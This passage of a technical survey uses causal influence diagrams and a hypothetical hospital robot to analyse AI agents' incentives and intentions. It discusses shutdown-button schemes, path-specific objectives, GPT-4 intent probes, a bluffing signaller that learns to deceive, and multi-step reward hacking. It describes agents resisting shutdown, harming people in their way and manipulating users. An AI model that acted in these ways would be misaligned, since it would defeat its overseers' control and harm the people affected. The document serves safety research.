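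The task-only world is also hard to establish outside a simulator, because the door is a recanting witness. A hospital could instead describe that world itself, for example as "the patient has the medicine at the end of the day". If a doctor then cancelled the dose for a good reason, the ward would no longer match the description, and the penalty would give the robot a reason to stop her.

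## Testing whether an agent is trying to cause an effect

Before switching the robot on, a designer would want to know that its penalty gives it a reason to stop a doctor. Pathway labels cannot show this because they record only what the hospital accepts. The designer has to work out from the robot's reward which parts of the ward the robot could benefit from influencing.

### Causal influence diagrams

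A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that includes an agent's choice and its goal. It has three kinds of node:

- A decision node, drawn as a square, stands for something the agent chooses.
- A utility node, drawn as a diamond, stands for something the agent tries to maximise. No arrows leave it.
- A chance node, drawn as a circle, stands for any other variable, whether or not chance affects it.

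An arrow from a variable into a decision node means the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses. A policy specifies a decision for everything the agent might observe. Once the agent has a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals work as before.

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices. Everitt, Carey and colleagues use these diagrams in *Agent Incentives* (2021) to predict what a machine-learning system will do if it is good at pursuing its objective.

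Suppose the hospital gives the robot a reward of 1 for the delivery and nothing for anything else. A is the decision node, and a new utility node U has the equation U = G. The other variables are chance nodes. Ward welfare is one of them because the reward does not depend on it. The only path from A to U is A → D → G → U.

### What the agent gains by influencing a variable

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) proposed an early test, in which an agent has an "intervention incentive" on a variable if it could get more reward by setting that variable however it liked. Carey and colleagues objected that this test includes events the agent cannot bring about. For example, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation.

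The later test considers only the influence that the agent's own decision can have. Write o for an optimal decision, d for some other decision, and U(o, X(d)) for the utility when the agent chooses o but the variable X takes the value it would have had under d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

E[U(o, X(d))] ≠ E[U(o)].

The difference between the two sides is the natural indirect effect on utility, through X, of switching from o to d. Because the optimal decision is the reference, the test measures how utility changes when the agent keeps its best plan but loses its influence over X.

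The robot's best plan is to act, which earns 1. If it acts but the fire door stays shut, as on an idle day, no medicine arrives and it earns 0, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the door. If it acts and either the corridor stays quiet or the patient stays awake, it still earns 1, so it has no such incentive on the noise or the drowsiness.

A designer can often get this answer from the diagram alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on X only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The door lies on such a path. The noise and the drowsiness lead only to ward welfare, which this robot's reward does not include. If a recommendation system is rewarded for clicks, the posts it shows affect the user's opinions, and those opinions affect later clicks. The opinions therefore lie on such a path, and the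 system may gain by changing them.

The path test is conclusive only when there is no path, which means the agent has no incentive. If there is a path, the agent has the incentive under some set of equations for that graph, but may not under the actual equations. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

An agent can have an incentive to control an effect without having an incentive to cause it. Suppose the hospital rewards the robot for ward welfare instead. Acting earns 4 but would earn 6 if the corridor stayed quiet, so the robot now has an instrumental control incentive on the noise. However, it would use any control it had to reduce the noise.

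### Effects that every good plan has

Carey's impact incentive also covers side effects. To apply it, the designer chooses a baseline policy, a measure of distance between two values of X, and a threshold. The agent has an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy moves X more than the threshold distance from its baseline value in at least one situation.

The graphical test is also looser, since it requires both X and a utility node to be downstream of the decision but doesn't require X to be on a path from the decision to that utility node. If no utility node is downstream of the decision, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so the agent has no reason to depart from the baseline.

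The table applies both tests to the robot that earns 1 for the delivery. The baseline is the idle robot, and any change counts as an impact.

| Variable | Reward if the robot acts but this variable stays as on an idle day | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire door, D | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery, G | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Noise, N | 1 | No | Yes |
| Drowsiness, R | 1 | No | Yes |
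| Ward welfare, W | 1 | No | Yes |

An impact incentive covers only the side effects that the agent cannot avoid without losing reward. If the robot could choose rubber wheels without losing reward, the quiet plan and the noisy plan would both be optimal. The impact incentive on the noise would disappear, although the robot might still pick the noisy wheels because its reward would be the same either way.

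Carey describes impact penalties as a way of limiting this incentive. But penalizing a variable also makes it part of the agent's utility. The agent then has an instrumental control incentive on a variable it would otherwise have affected only in passing, and it will try to hold that variable near its baseline. This is why the robot would stop a doctor from cancelling a dose.

Whether that is desirable depends on what the designer wants to prevent. If the concern is deliberate manipulation, Carey recommends removing the incentive through the training objective, though the variable may still drift for other reasons. An impact penalty is more suitable if the designer knows what value the variable should have and wants to prevent any drift. His example is a recommendation system whose operators want it to counteract content creators who are pushing users towards political extremism.

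The distance in each situation is hard to measure because nobody can observe both worlds at once. Carey notes that a designer can instead compare the variable's probability distributions under the two policies, which experiments can measure.

### Defining intention

Incentives describe what optimal agents would gain. To say what a particular agent was trying to do when it acted, researchers need a definition of intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, build theirs in three steps, using the agent's own beliefs and preferences:

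1. An agent intended an action if it had at least two options and expected no other option to be better.
2. It intended to affect a set of variables if, once those variables were certain to take the values the action gives them, some alternative action would be at least as good. The set must be as small as possible.
3. Among the values it thought those variables might take, it intended the one with the highest expected utility.

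The third step is needed for cases like the robotic surgeon, which intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the patient's death.

The robot earns 1 for delivering the medicine, and its alternative is to stay idle. If the door were certain to be open anyway, the medicine would arrive and staying idle would also earn 1, so the robot intends to open the door. If the noise were certain to happen anyway, staying idle would still earn 0, so the robot does not intend the noise.

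The second step refers to a set of effects because guaranteeing one may leave the agent with a reason to act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a bomber who would gain from the deaths of two people at the same table. He would plant the bomb even if either one were certain to die anyway. He loses his reason to plant it only if both deaths are certain, so he intends both.

The result also depends on which alternatives the analyst allows. In one of their examples, a donor values schools and clinics equally. His chosen programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and a rival programme supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each costs him 1 unit in overheads, so they are worth 8 and 6. If 5 schools were guaranteed support whatever he chose, the rival programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and he would switch. If 4 clinics were guaranteed support instead, he wouldn't. Under the test, he intends only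 to support schools when the alternative is the rival programme, which seems wrong. When the alternative is doing nothing, he intends to support both, because guaranteeing support for only the schools or only the clinics wouldn't make doing nothing worth 8.

The choice of variables also matters. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it hits a man and stops before it reaches five others. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the person who diverted it intended the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, he intended the death. Similarly, if the hospital has given the smoke its own variable, the robot intends an open door but not the ward's exposure to smoke.

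Ward and colleagues keep the idea of the second step but apply it to particular outcomes in particular situations. Let a be the action taken, a′ an alternative, and Y a set of variables. The agent intends the outcomes of Y if

E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′, Y(a))],

where Y(a) holds each variable at its value under a, but only in the situations where the agent meant to cause that value. Neither the set of variables nor the set of situations may contain anything unnecessary.

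The restriction to situations corrects a fault in the third step above. Suppose a video recommender earns most when a user falls asleep with the app running, and it cannot influence whether that happens. Because this is the best possible outcome for the recommender, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that it intends the user to watch only in cases where the user is asleep. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the user to watch only in cases where its choice of video makes the difference. Likewise, if staff sometimes prop the fire door open themselves, the robot would intend the open door only on days when they don't.

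Both versions still have problems. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies for good grades, which will also get her a job. She values each at 10 and the effort at −1. If the grades were guaranteed, she would have no reason to study, because the job follows from them. If only the job were guaranteed, she would still study for the grades. Under the smallest-set rule, she therefore intends the grades but not the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, so that the grades are only a means. Ward and colleagues use the same rule, so the same case is a problem for their definition.

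### Tests on real agents

These definitions refer to an agent's beliefs, which are hard to inspect in a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a version that uses only behaviour. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. If so, the agent intended that outcome, perhaps along with others.

In three such trials on the ward, the hospital could prop the fire door open in advance, play a recording of rattling wheels in the corridor, or give the patient a mild sedative. The robot that earns 1 for the delivery would change its plan only in the first trial, because it would no longer have to open the door.

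Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and belief-based versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and departs from its default only for a strictly higher reward. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly.

Ward and colleagues first apply their method to published results on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end of the level. The agent therefore does not seem to have intended to get the coin, although it had collected the coin throughout training. Ward and colleagues could not check every combination of outcomes, so the evidence shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places,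 stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it.

Ward and colleagues then tried the method on GPT-4. A user who reported a possible heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 urged the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

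In another trial, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and stopped when the user mentioned bananas unprompted. When the user mentioned apples instead, it kept hinting. When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation to monkeys, so the test also detects effects that an agent intends as a means to its goal.

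A third trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised the text until the user named the explosive, in which case the teaching was unintentional. Or it may have recognised the text all along, and the explicit mention made it put more weight on avoiding harm, in which case the teaching may have been intentional.

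A sentence in a prompt cannot make an outcome certain without also changing what the model attends to. The ambulance trial has the same weakness. All of these GPT-4 trials are single demonstrations, with no count of how often the model behaved this way. The CoinRun evidence is stronger because moving a coin changes little else.

Even with good experiments, the answer can depend on what the observer treats as the agent. Carey considers a Q-learner, a program that learns to predict how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest prediction. If the agent is the whole program and its utility is reward, the future state of its environment lies on the path to utility, so the program may have an incentive to shape that state. If the agent is only the part that picks the action, its effect on the future state is a side effect. The program behaves the same way in both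 cases, and Carey warns that the harm it causes may be finely tuned to the reward in either.

### A means with a backup route

Suppose the robot plans to take the lift if the fire door does not open. L is 1 if the robot uses the lift, and the medicine arrives if either D or L is 1. On an ordinary run, the door opens and the robot does not use the lift.

If the robot acts but the door stays shut, it takes the lift and still earns 1. So it has no instrumental control incentive on the door, even though the door is on the path to the reward. It also has none on the lift, which it doesn't normally use. But if it could use neither route, it would earn 0. Removing influences one at a time misses this incentive, just as it misses harms when either of two causes is enough, as on the draughty ward. Carey's version of the incentive applies to sets of variables, and under it the robot does have an incentive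 on the door and the lift together.

Both definitions of intention give a different answer because they start from the idle robot and add one influence. If the door were certain to be open, the idle robot would also earn 1, so the robot intends to open the door but not to leave the lift unused. Carey calls this additive intent and proposes a counterpart, subtractive intent, based on the smallest set of influences whose loss would make the plan no better than the alternative. Here that set contains both routes.

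| Test | Door | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Path from the decision to the reward | Yes | Yes |
| Instrumental control incentive on this variable alone | No | No |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner; Ward and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Subtractive intent | Yes | Yes |

The third row is useful to a hospital that wants to know why the robot opened the door on a particular morning. If the hospital wants to keep the robot out of the lift, the last row is more useful, because the robot will use the lift when it finds the fire door locked.

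The answer changes if we compare the plan with going straight to the lift. That also earns 1, so the alternative is as good as the plan even if no outcome is guaranteed, and by this test the robot intends neither the open door nor the delivery. When there are backup routes, comparing the plan with doing nothing is therefore safer.

A backup can also come from someone else. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which Jones poisons Smith, but a man called Black would have made him shoot Smith if he hadn't. They conclude that if Jones were sure Black would succeed, he would bear no blame for the death by their measure, which depends on how much his action raised its probability. But he would still intend to kill Smith.

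Ward and colleagues reach the opposite result in a corollary, which states that an agent never intends an outcome that would occur under every policy. But their own definition does not always imply this. Suppose a nurse brings the medicine whenever the door stays shut, and the robot earns 10 if the medicine arrives and loses 1 if she has to make the trip. The medicine always arrives, and acting earns 10 while idleness earns 9. If only the delivery were certain, idleness would still earn 9. If it were certain only that the nurse stays at her desk, an idle robot would leave the medicine undelivered and earn 0. Idleness earns as much as acting only if both are certain, so by the definition the robot intends the delivery, even though the medicine would have come anyway.

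The proof of the corollary assumes that an action cannot cause an outcome that would have happened without it, but the definition of causation that Ward and colleagues adopt allows this. For example, a child's rock that breaks a bottle is the cause even if a second child was waiting to throw and would have broken it otherwise.

### When the agent's reasons and the designer's labels disagree

The robot's reasons for acting come from its reward. When it earns a reward of 1 for the delivery, those reasons match the hospital's labels in only some cases.

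| Effect | Does the robot act in order to cause it? | Does the hospital want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Yes | Yes |
| Open fire door | Yes | Not if the fire officer decides |
| Patient's pain relief | No | Yes |
| Noise | No | No |

For the robot, the open door is a means that the fire officer forbids. Resisting shutdown would be another forbidden means. Tests of incentives and intention are good at finding cases like these because the agent's reward depends on the forbidden effect. The agent will also tend to look for another way to achieve the effect if someone blocks the first way, as the robot with the lift does.

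The pain relief is the reverse case. The hospital bought the robot to relieve pain, but the robot isn't trying to do that. If somebody replaced the medicine with water, the robot would deliver the water just as readily. Similarly, the first CoinRun agent wasn't trying to get the coin, though its designers wanted it to, and they could not have noticed this as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level.

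The noise does harm even though no test shows that the robot is trying to cause it, so a designer who checks only for incentives will miss it. The hospital could account for both the noise and the pain relief by rewarding the robot for ward welfare. But then every variable that affects welfare, including drowsiness, would lie on a path to the reward. The robot would get a reward of 5 instead of 4 if the patient stayed awake, so it would have an incentive to control how alert the patient is, which the doctor may prefer to decide herself.

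## Training an agent on permitted pathways only

The hospital could train the robot on a path-specific objective, which credits an agent only for the effect of its action along permitted pathways. Changing the patient's alertness would then neither raise nor lower the robot's reward. Penalising the robot for any change in alertness, by contrast, would give it a reason to stop the doctor from giving a sedative.

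### Ignoring influence through one channel

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor and Olah, 2016) gives an early rule of this kind. In its example, an AI's reward signal comes from a program that the AI could rewrite. The designer wants the AI to seek a high reward without counting anything it could gain by editing the program.

Let A be the action, B the channel to ignore, C the outcome and U(C) its utility. The AI may choose at random, so d stands for the probabilities it gives its actions, and d′ for some other set of probabilities. The rule scores d′ as

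v<sub>d</sub>(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, B ~ P(B | do(A)), A′ ~ d′ and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

The sign ~ means "drawn from". The current plan d is optimal if no other plan d′ would score higher while the channel kept behaving as it does under d. Pearl's procedure also uses one action to determine the channel and another to determine everything else, but it fixes the reference action in advance, whereas here the reference is the AI's own plan.

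Taylor and Olah apply the rule to an AI with a shutdown button. The AI's utility depends on whether anyone has pressed the button.

| Action | Is the button pressed? | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes, by the AI | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes, by the humans | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

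An ordinary maximiser scores the four actions by their actual outcomes, which are worth 0, 5, 0 and 9, so it destroys the button. Under the rule, the AI treats the button as pressed with some fixed probability p, and the scores become 10p, 5p, 10(1 − p) and 9(1 − p). Pressing the button never scores higher than shutting down, and destroying it never scores higher than making 10 paperclips, so the AI has no reason to press or destroy the button.

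However, neither remaining action is optimal alone. If the AI always makes paperclips, the humans always press the button, and shutting down would score better. If it always shuts down, nobody presses the button, and making paperclips would score better. The only optimal plan is to choose each action half the time, which makes p one half and gives both actions a score of 5.

That score is hypothetical, because the actual utility is 0 either way. If the AI shuts down, nobody has pressed the button, and if it makes paperclips, the humans press it. Although the rule protects the button, it leaves the AI useless.

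Taylor and Olah also describe a ten-step game in which the AI can make one paperclip per step and the humans press the button after the eighth paperclip. If they press it, the utility is the number of steps for which the AI is off. Taylor and Olah suggest making 7 paperclips half the time and 8 the other half, then shutting down, which scores 5. But an AI that can see the button could make 8 paperclips and carry on only if the button stays unpressed, which scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If the AI follows this second plan with probability 5/9 and otherwise shuts down at once, both options score about 5.6, but the actual average utility is about 1.1.

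The rule also makes the AI ignore information about the channel. Suppose the humans press the button if a fair coin lands heads, and the AI sees the coin before making either a paperclip or a staple. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed and 0 otherwise, while a staple is worth 2 if the button is not pressed and 0 otherwise. An AI that made a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails would average 2.5. But the rule draws the button's position independently of what the AI has seen, so a paperclip has an expected value of 1.5 and a staple 1, whatever the coin shows. The AI therefore makes only paperclips and averages 1.5.

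Ignoring the coin doesn't guard against anything, because the AI can't influence it. The result could still be defended on the grounds that the coin matters only through the button, which the designer asked the AI to ignore. But a designer would also want an AI that sees its operators reaching for the button to wind down safely, and under this rule the AI gives their movements no weight.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes drawing the channel from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the plan being evaluated, which cuts the arrow from the action to the channel. A commenter on the note objects that this distribution may not match reality. If it comes from random actions that would never lead anyone to press the button, the AI will be certain that the button is unpressed and will not check.

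Another commenter describes an AI that buys a lottery ticket and arranges for someone to press the button unless the ticket wins. If the button is unpressed, the ticket has won, so a formula that conditions on observing an unpressed button will rate the plan highly. Taylor and Olah's formula avoids this problem because it sets the button by intervention, which gives no information about whether the ticket won.

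### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues use an intervention too, along with a reference that the designer chooses in advance. Their method protects what they call delicate state, a part of the environment that is both subtle and manipulable. Subtle means that it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable means that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. They give five reasons why a state might be subtle:

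- It may have no defensible ranking of better and worse values, as with a user's political views.
- A ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to write it down correctly.
- The reward may be unenforceable because the state includes the machinery that delivers it. An agent that alters the machinery may also remove the penalty for altering it.
- The law may forbid the reward, as it might for a trading agent paid to move a market price.
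- The designers may want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward does not protect it, since a recommender rewarded only for clicks can still get more clicks by changing users' opinions.

### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues remove every arrow into the protected variables Z from the action or from the unprotected part of the environment. They then define the path-specific objective as the effect of the action under evaluation, a, on the agent's total reward, U, relative to a default action, ā, along the remaining arrows.

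Pearl's procedure turns this into something simple. The equations that use Z receive the values it would have had under ā, since no change reaches Z along a permitted arrow. Every other variable responds to a as usual. The objective is therefore

E[U(a, Z(ā))] − E[U(ā)].

This objective is the natural direct effect of the action on the agent's reward, with the protected variables Z as the mediator. The second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. Training on the objective amounts to ordinary training in an imagined world where Z takes the values it would have had under the default action. No path in that world runs from the action through Z to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

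Suppose the hospital rewards its robot for ward welfare but protects the patient's drowsiness, R, by scoring each plan as if R had the value it would have with an idle robot. The patient stays awake in that imagined world, so the robot's plan scores 10 − 0 − 3 − 2 = 5, although actual welfare is 4. A robot rewarded for actual welfare could gain 1 by waking the patient with strong coffee. Under the path-specific objective, the robot scores 5 whether or not it gives the coffee.

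An agent that acts repeatedly evaluates one action at a time, assuming that it will afterwards follow the policy it currently expects to follow.

### Estimating the protected variables' course

Somebody has to supply the course that Z would have taken. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

- **Policy baseline.** The designer picks a trustworthy default policy and simulates how the protected variables would develop under it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled choice, but it needs a good simulator of the whole system.
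- **State baseline.** The designer writes a rule for how the protected variables tend to change by themselves. This needs knowledge of those variables but no model of a default policy.
- **Fixed state.** The designer holds the protected variables at their current values, which is reasonable if they change little.

Suppose patients grow drowsy in the evening even without medicine. With a policy baseline, the hospital would simulate the evening with an idle robot. With a state baseline, it might use a rule from its records, such as "patients grow drowsy at about nine". With a fixed state, it would assume the patient stays as alert as when the robot set out.

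The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If the hospital took the patient's alertness from a chart that a nurse fills in after the delivery, the robot could improve its score by affecting the chart, and the incentive would return. In the extreme case, where the designer uses the values that Z actually takes, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise its total reward by any route.

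A poor estimate is less dangerous. Experiments cannot determine the effect over several steps, so the designer has to rely on a simulator or an approximation. But all three baselines remove the incentive even when inaccurate, because none lets the action influence the value the objective uses for Z. An inaccurate baseline can still make the agent choose badly. For example, the hospital's robot might plan a late delivery that needs an alert patient.

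Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals fit this scheme, although their inventors described them differently.

| Earlier proposal | What it protects | What stands in for the protected part |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | The source of the agent's reward | A reward for a different action, drawn from the agent's own policy |
| Counterfactual reward functions | The reward function | The reward function as it would be under another policy |
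| Frozen preference model | A user's preferences | A fixed model learned beforehand |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function | The present reward function, also applied to future states |
| Context swapping | The environment that a learner has shaped | An environment from a pool, reassigned at each step |
| Taylor and Olah's rule | Any chosen channel | The channel's behaviour under the agent's own plan |

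Context swapping only weakens the incentive, because the learner encounters the same environment again after a few steps. Removing an incentive is safe only if the protected part can withstand accidents. The other proposals share this limitation, which Farquhar and colleagues say nobody had acknowledged.

### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues first test the objective in a small grid world, where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of only 1 because it takes so long. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. The agent can push the person into the water, which earns no reward by itself but clears the short way.

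In a setting this simple, the designers can write a corrected return that subtracts 11 for barging. They use it only to evaluate the agents, because the method is meant for cases where nobody could write such a correction.

| Agent | Behaviour | Return | Path-specific return | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | – | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
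| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Adapts to where the person is | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent uses the fixed-state baseline. While the person is on the path, it evaluates every plan as though the person will stay there. Under that assumption, barging and then trying the short way is worth 0, so the agent takes the long way. Its ordinary return is low. The designers wanted this because the ordinary return leaves out something they care about.

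In the last row, the agent acts at random one time in ten, so it sometimes pushes the person in by accident. The person's current position is then the river, and the agent takes the short way and gets the full 10 points. The two returns differ by 0.53, the average effect of an 11-point penalty on about one run in twenty.

After an accidental push, an agent that takes the short way gets a corrected return of 10 − 11 = −1, while one that never takes it gets 1 − 11 = −10. Farquhar and colleagues regard adapting to the push as desirable in many cases, because the agent responds to a changed world without having changed it on purpose. But the agent also runs past a person in the water, because its objective gives it no reason to push someone in or to help them afterwards.

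### Recommendations that change their audience

The second test concerns recommender systems. Suppose a website shows a user five links, one after another, and the user leaves as soon as one doesn't appeal. The user has a 50% chance of clicking any link about cats. The user has only a 40% chance of clicking the first link about pandas, but reading it creates an interest in them, and the user then clicks every later panda link.

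Five cat links get 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda links get 2. A site that maximises clicks therefore shows pandas, which changes what the user likes. If the objective instead scores links with the user's interests held fixed, the panda links score only 0.66, so the site shows cats. This objective gives no credit for clicks gained by changing the user's interests, which the site shouldn't exploit.

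Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger version of this problem in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and small neural networks predict what each user will click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users grow more interested in the topics they see. The researchers protected the users' preferences but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may earn loyalty by being good.

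In this simulation, the incentive comes from a selection step. Each network learns to predict clicks, and every 10 steps the best networks replace the worst. A network whose users have become more predictable scores well, so the simulation copies it. The path-specific version changes only this score by calculating how well each network would have done if its users' preferences had followed the baseline.

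When the experiment was repeated with 100 random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping looked better at first because it slowed learning, but it later made the networks more accurate, and preferences then drifted further.

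Preferences still drifted under every method, even when the networks recommended articles at random. Users in this simulation grow interested in whatever they see, and they change faster when they see the same topic repeatedly. An accurate network therefore causes drift by repeatedly showing people their favourite topics. If every article a site offers changes its readers' preferences, no rule for choosing among them can prevent drift.

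### Stability

An agent with a path-specific objective does not use the protected variable as a means, but it does not look after it either. The hospital's robot may do worse at this than a robot rewarded for welfare. Suppose the double dose, which raises the harm from drowsiness to 6, is also quicker to hand over, so the fire door is open for less time and the risk falls from 3 to 2.

| Dose | Path-specific score, drowsiness protected | Actual ward welfare |
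|---|---|---|
| Single | 10 − 0 − 3 − 2 = 5 | 10 − 1 − 3 − 2 = 4 |
| Double | 10 − 0 − 2 − 2 = 6 | 10 − 6 − 2 − 2 = 0 |

The robot trained on the path-specific objective gives the double dose because the hospital, by protecting drowsiness, removed the only term in the objective that gave the robot a reason to avoid causing drowsiness.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add that removing an agent's incentive over a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. They also borrow computer security's distinction between protection from accidents and protection from deliberate acts. Making people type a repository's name before they delete it prevents accidents but does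 not stop anyone who wants to delete it. Path-specific objectives suit states that, like this repository, have only the first kind of protection.

One bad outcome from ordinary behaviour is enough to show that a state is unstable. Nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable, and Farquhar and colleagues describe stability as an empirical question and a matter of degree. They think it may be reasonable to assume stability for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for those that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences.

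The case for the isolated code is stronger. People's political views have withstood persuasion so far, but a recommender might expose people to more of one kind of material than any campaign could. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the articles that most interest a user, given the user's present views, also happen to be the ones that would radicalise them. The recommender would then radicalise people without any incentive to do so.

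### When other variables reveal the protected one

Farquhar and colleagues relate instability to a problem that Armstrong and Gorman raised in 2021. If a protected variable shares information with the agent's utility, the agent might systematically influence that variable even without an incentive to do so.

Suppose an algorithm chooses an opponent for each new player and is rewarded with the price of whatever the player buys afterwards. If the opponent wins with an expensive weapon, the player may conclude that the weapon decided the match, and buy it. To prevent this, the company protects the player's ranking of the weapons by training the algorithm to choose the opponent who would lead to the most spending if that ranking had stayed as it was.

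This works if the choice is between a longsword for 5 and a flashier sword for 20 that is no better in play. Both opponents teach the newcomer that swords are useful, and only the newcomer's ranking of the two swords differs. Under the original ranking, the newcomer would buy the cheaper sword after either match, so the algorithm gains nothing by sending the opponent with the flashy one.

If a mace at the same price replaces the flashy sword, a newcomer who loses to a mace comes to overrate maces but also starts learning to use one.

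| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player gains | Player's ranking | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Unchanged | 5 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace on top | 20 |
| Mace | Mace | Unchanged | Never observed |

The protected objective depends on the last row, which describes a player who has gained the mace skill without changing the ranking. The algorithm has no data on such players, so it has to extrapolate. In its data, the skill appears whenever the manipulation succeeds, so the skill serves as a proxy for the ranking, and two explanations of spending fit equally well. If the ranking drives spending, this player would spend 5, and the protection works. If the skill drives spending, the player would spend 20, and an algorithm that learns this explanation keeps sending newcomers against maces, as though the company had protected nothing.

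More data may not help much. Players who learn the mace without changing their ranking will be rare and probably unlike most players. One might be an artist who ignores a weapon's power and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then decide how to treat every newcomer based on a few such players.

This objection is strongest against agents that learn their model from experience. In a simulator with known equations, the last row has a definite answer, but even a correct answer might be unwelcome. If the skill does increase spending, the objective correctly credits the algorithm for sending newcomers against maces, because nobody protected the skill.

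Supporters of the method can fairly reply that it was meant to stop an agent from using a variable as a means, not to prevent side effects. But this doesn't answer the objection, because an algorithm that has learned the wrong explanation chooses its opponents just as a deliberate manipulator would, and its victims lose the same amount.

Another reply is to protect the skill too. The algorithm might still raise spending in other ways, for example by choosing an opponent who takes all the newcomer's possessions, so that the newcomer has to replace them. The company could protect those possessions next, but each addition leaves the algorithm less able to raise spending, and at some point the company might as well pick opponents at random. That may be a good outcome for the game. Blocking pathways is riskier in a hospital, because the patient may need any of them.

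A designer can also collect data in which the protected variable could not change. Carey and colleagues suggested learning a model of users' clicks by showing each user only one post, so that no earlier post could have changed the user's opinions. This excludes most of the data that a recommender would normally learn from.

### Protecting another agent's decision

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) used a path-specific objective to prevent deception. The objective protected another agent's decision by giving the learning agent no credit for influencing it.

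In the war game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It either defends or retreats, and an opponent who cannot see its strength observes this action before deciding whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for taking the action that suits its strength, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller, and its best response is to attack whenever it sees a retreat.

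A signaller that always defends gets 3 when strong and 2 when weak, averaging 2.9. An honest signaller retreats when weak, is attacked and gets 1, averaging 2.8, so an ordinary learner bluffs. Sahbane and colleagues removed the arrow from the signaller's action to the opponent's decision during training. The signaller then counted only the payoff of 1 for choosing the suitable action, and learned to be honest.

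Their other game shows the drawback. The signaller sees a number that the opponent has to guess, and it earns a reward when the guess is right. One time in ten, it would earn more if the opponent made a particular wrong guess. The signaller can earn a reward only by influencing the opponent, so it has nothing to learn once that influence is removed. Sahbane and colleagues point out that the objective rules out teaching, persuading and coordinating as well as deceiving.

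They compare the path-specific objective with shielding, in which a checker lets the agent adopt a better policy only if that policy isn't deceptive. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games. The comparison favours shielding partly because the games are so small that the checker can go through every possible situation. The opponent's policy also never changes, and the researchers have to supply a safe starting policy. Still, shielding distinguishes honest reports from false ones, whereas the path-specific objective treats both as forbidden influence.

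The hospital would face the same difficulty with the robot that leaves medicine at the bedside for a nurse to give. If the hospital protected the nurse's decision, the robot would plan as if she stayed at her desk. The medicine would then have no effect in the robot's calculation, so the plan would score −3 − 2 = −5 and the robot would stay idle.

### Replacing future rewards with approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a similar idea to agents that learn long plans. Their target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the agent maximises

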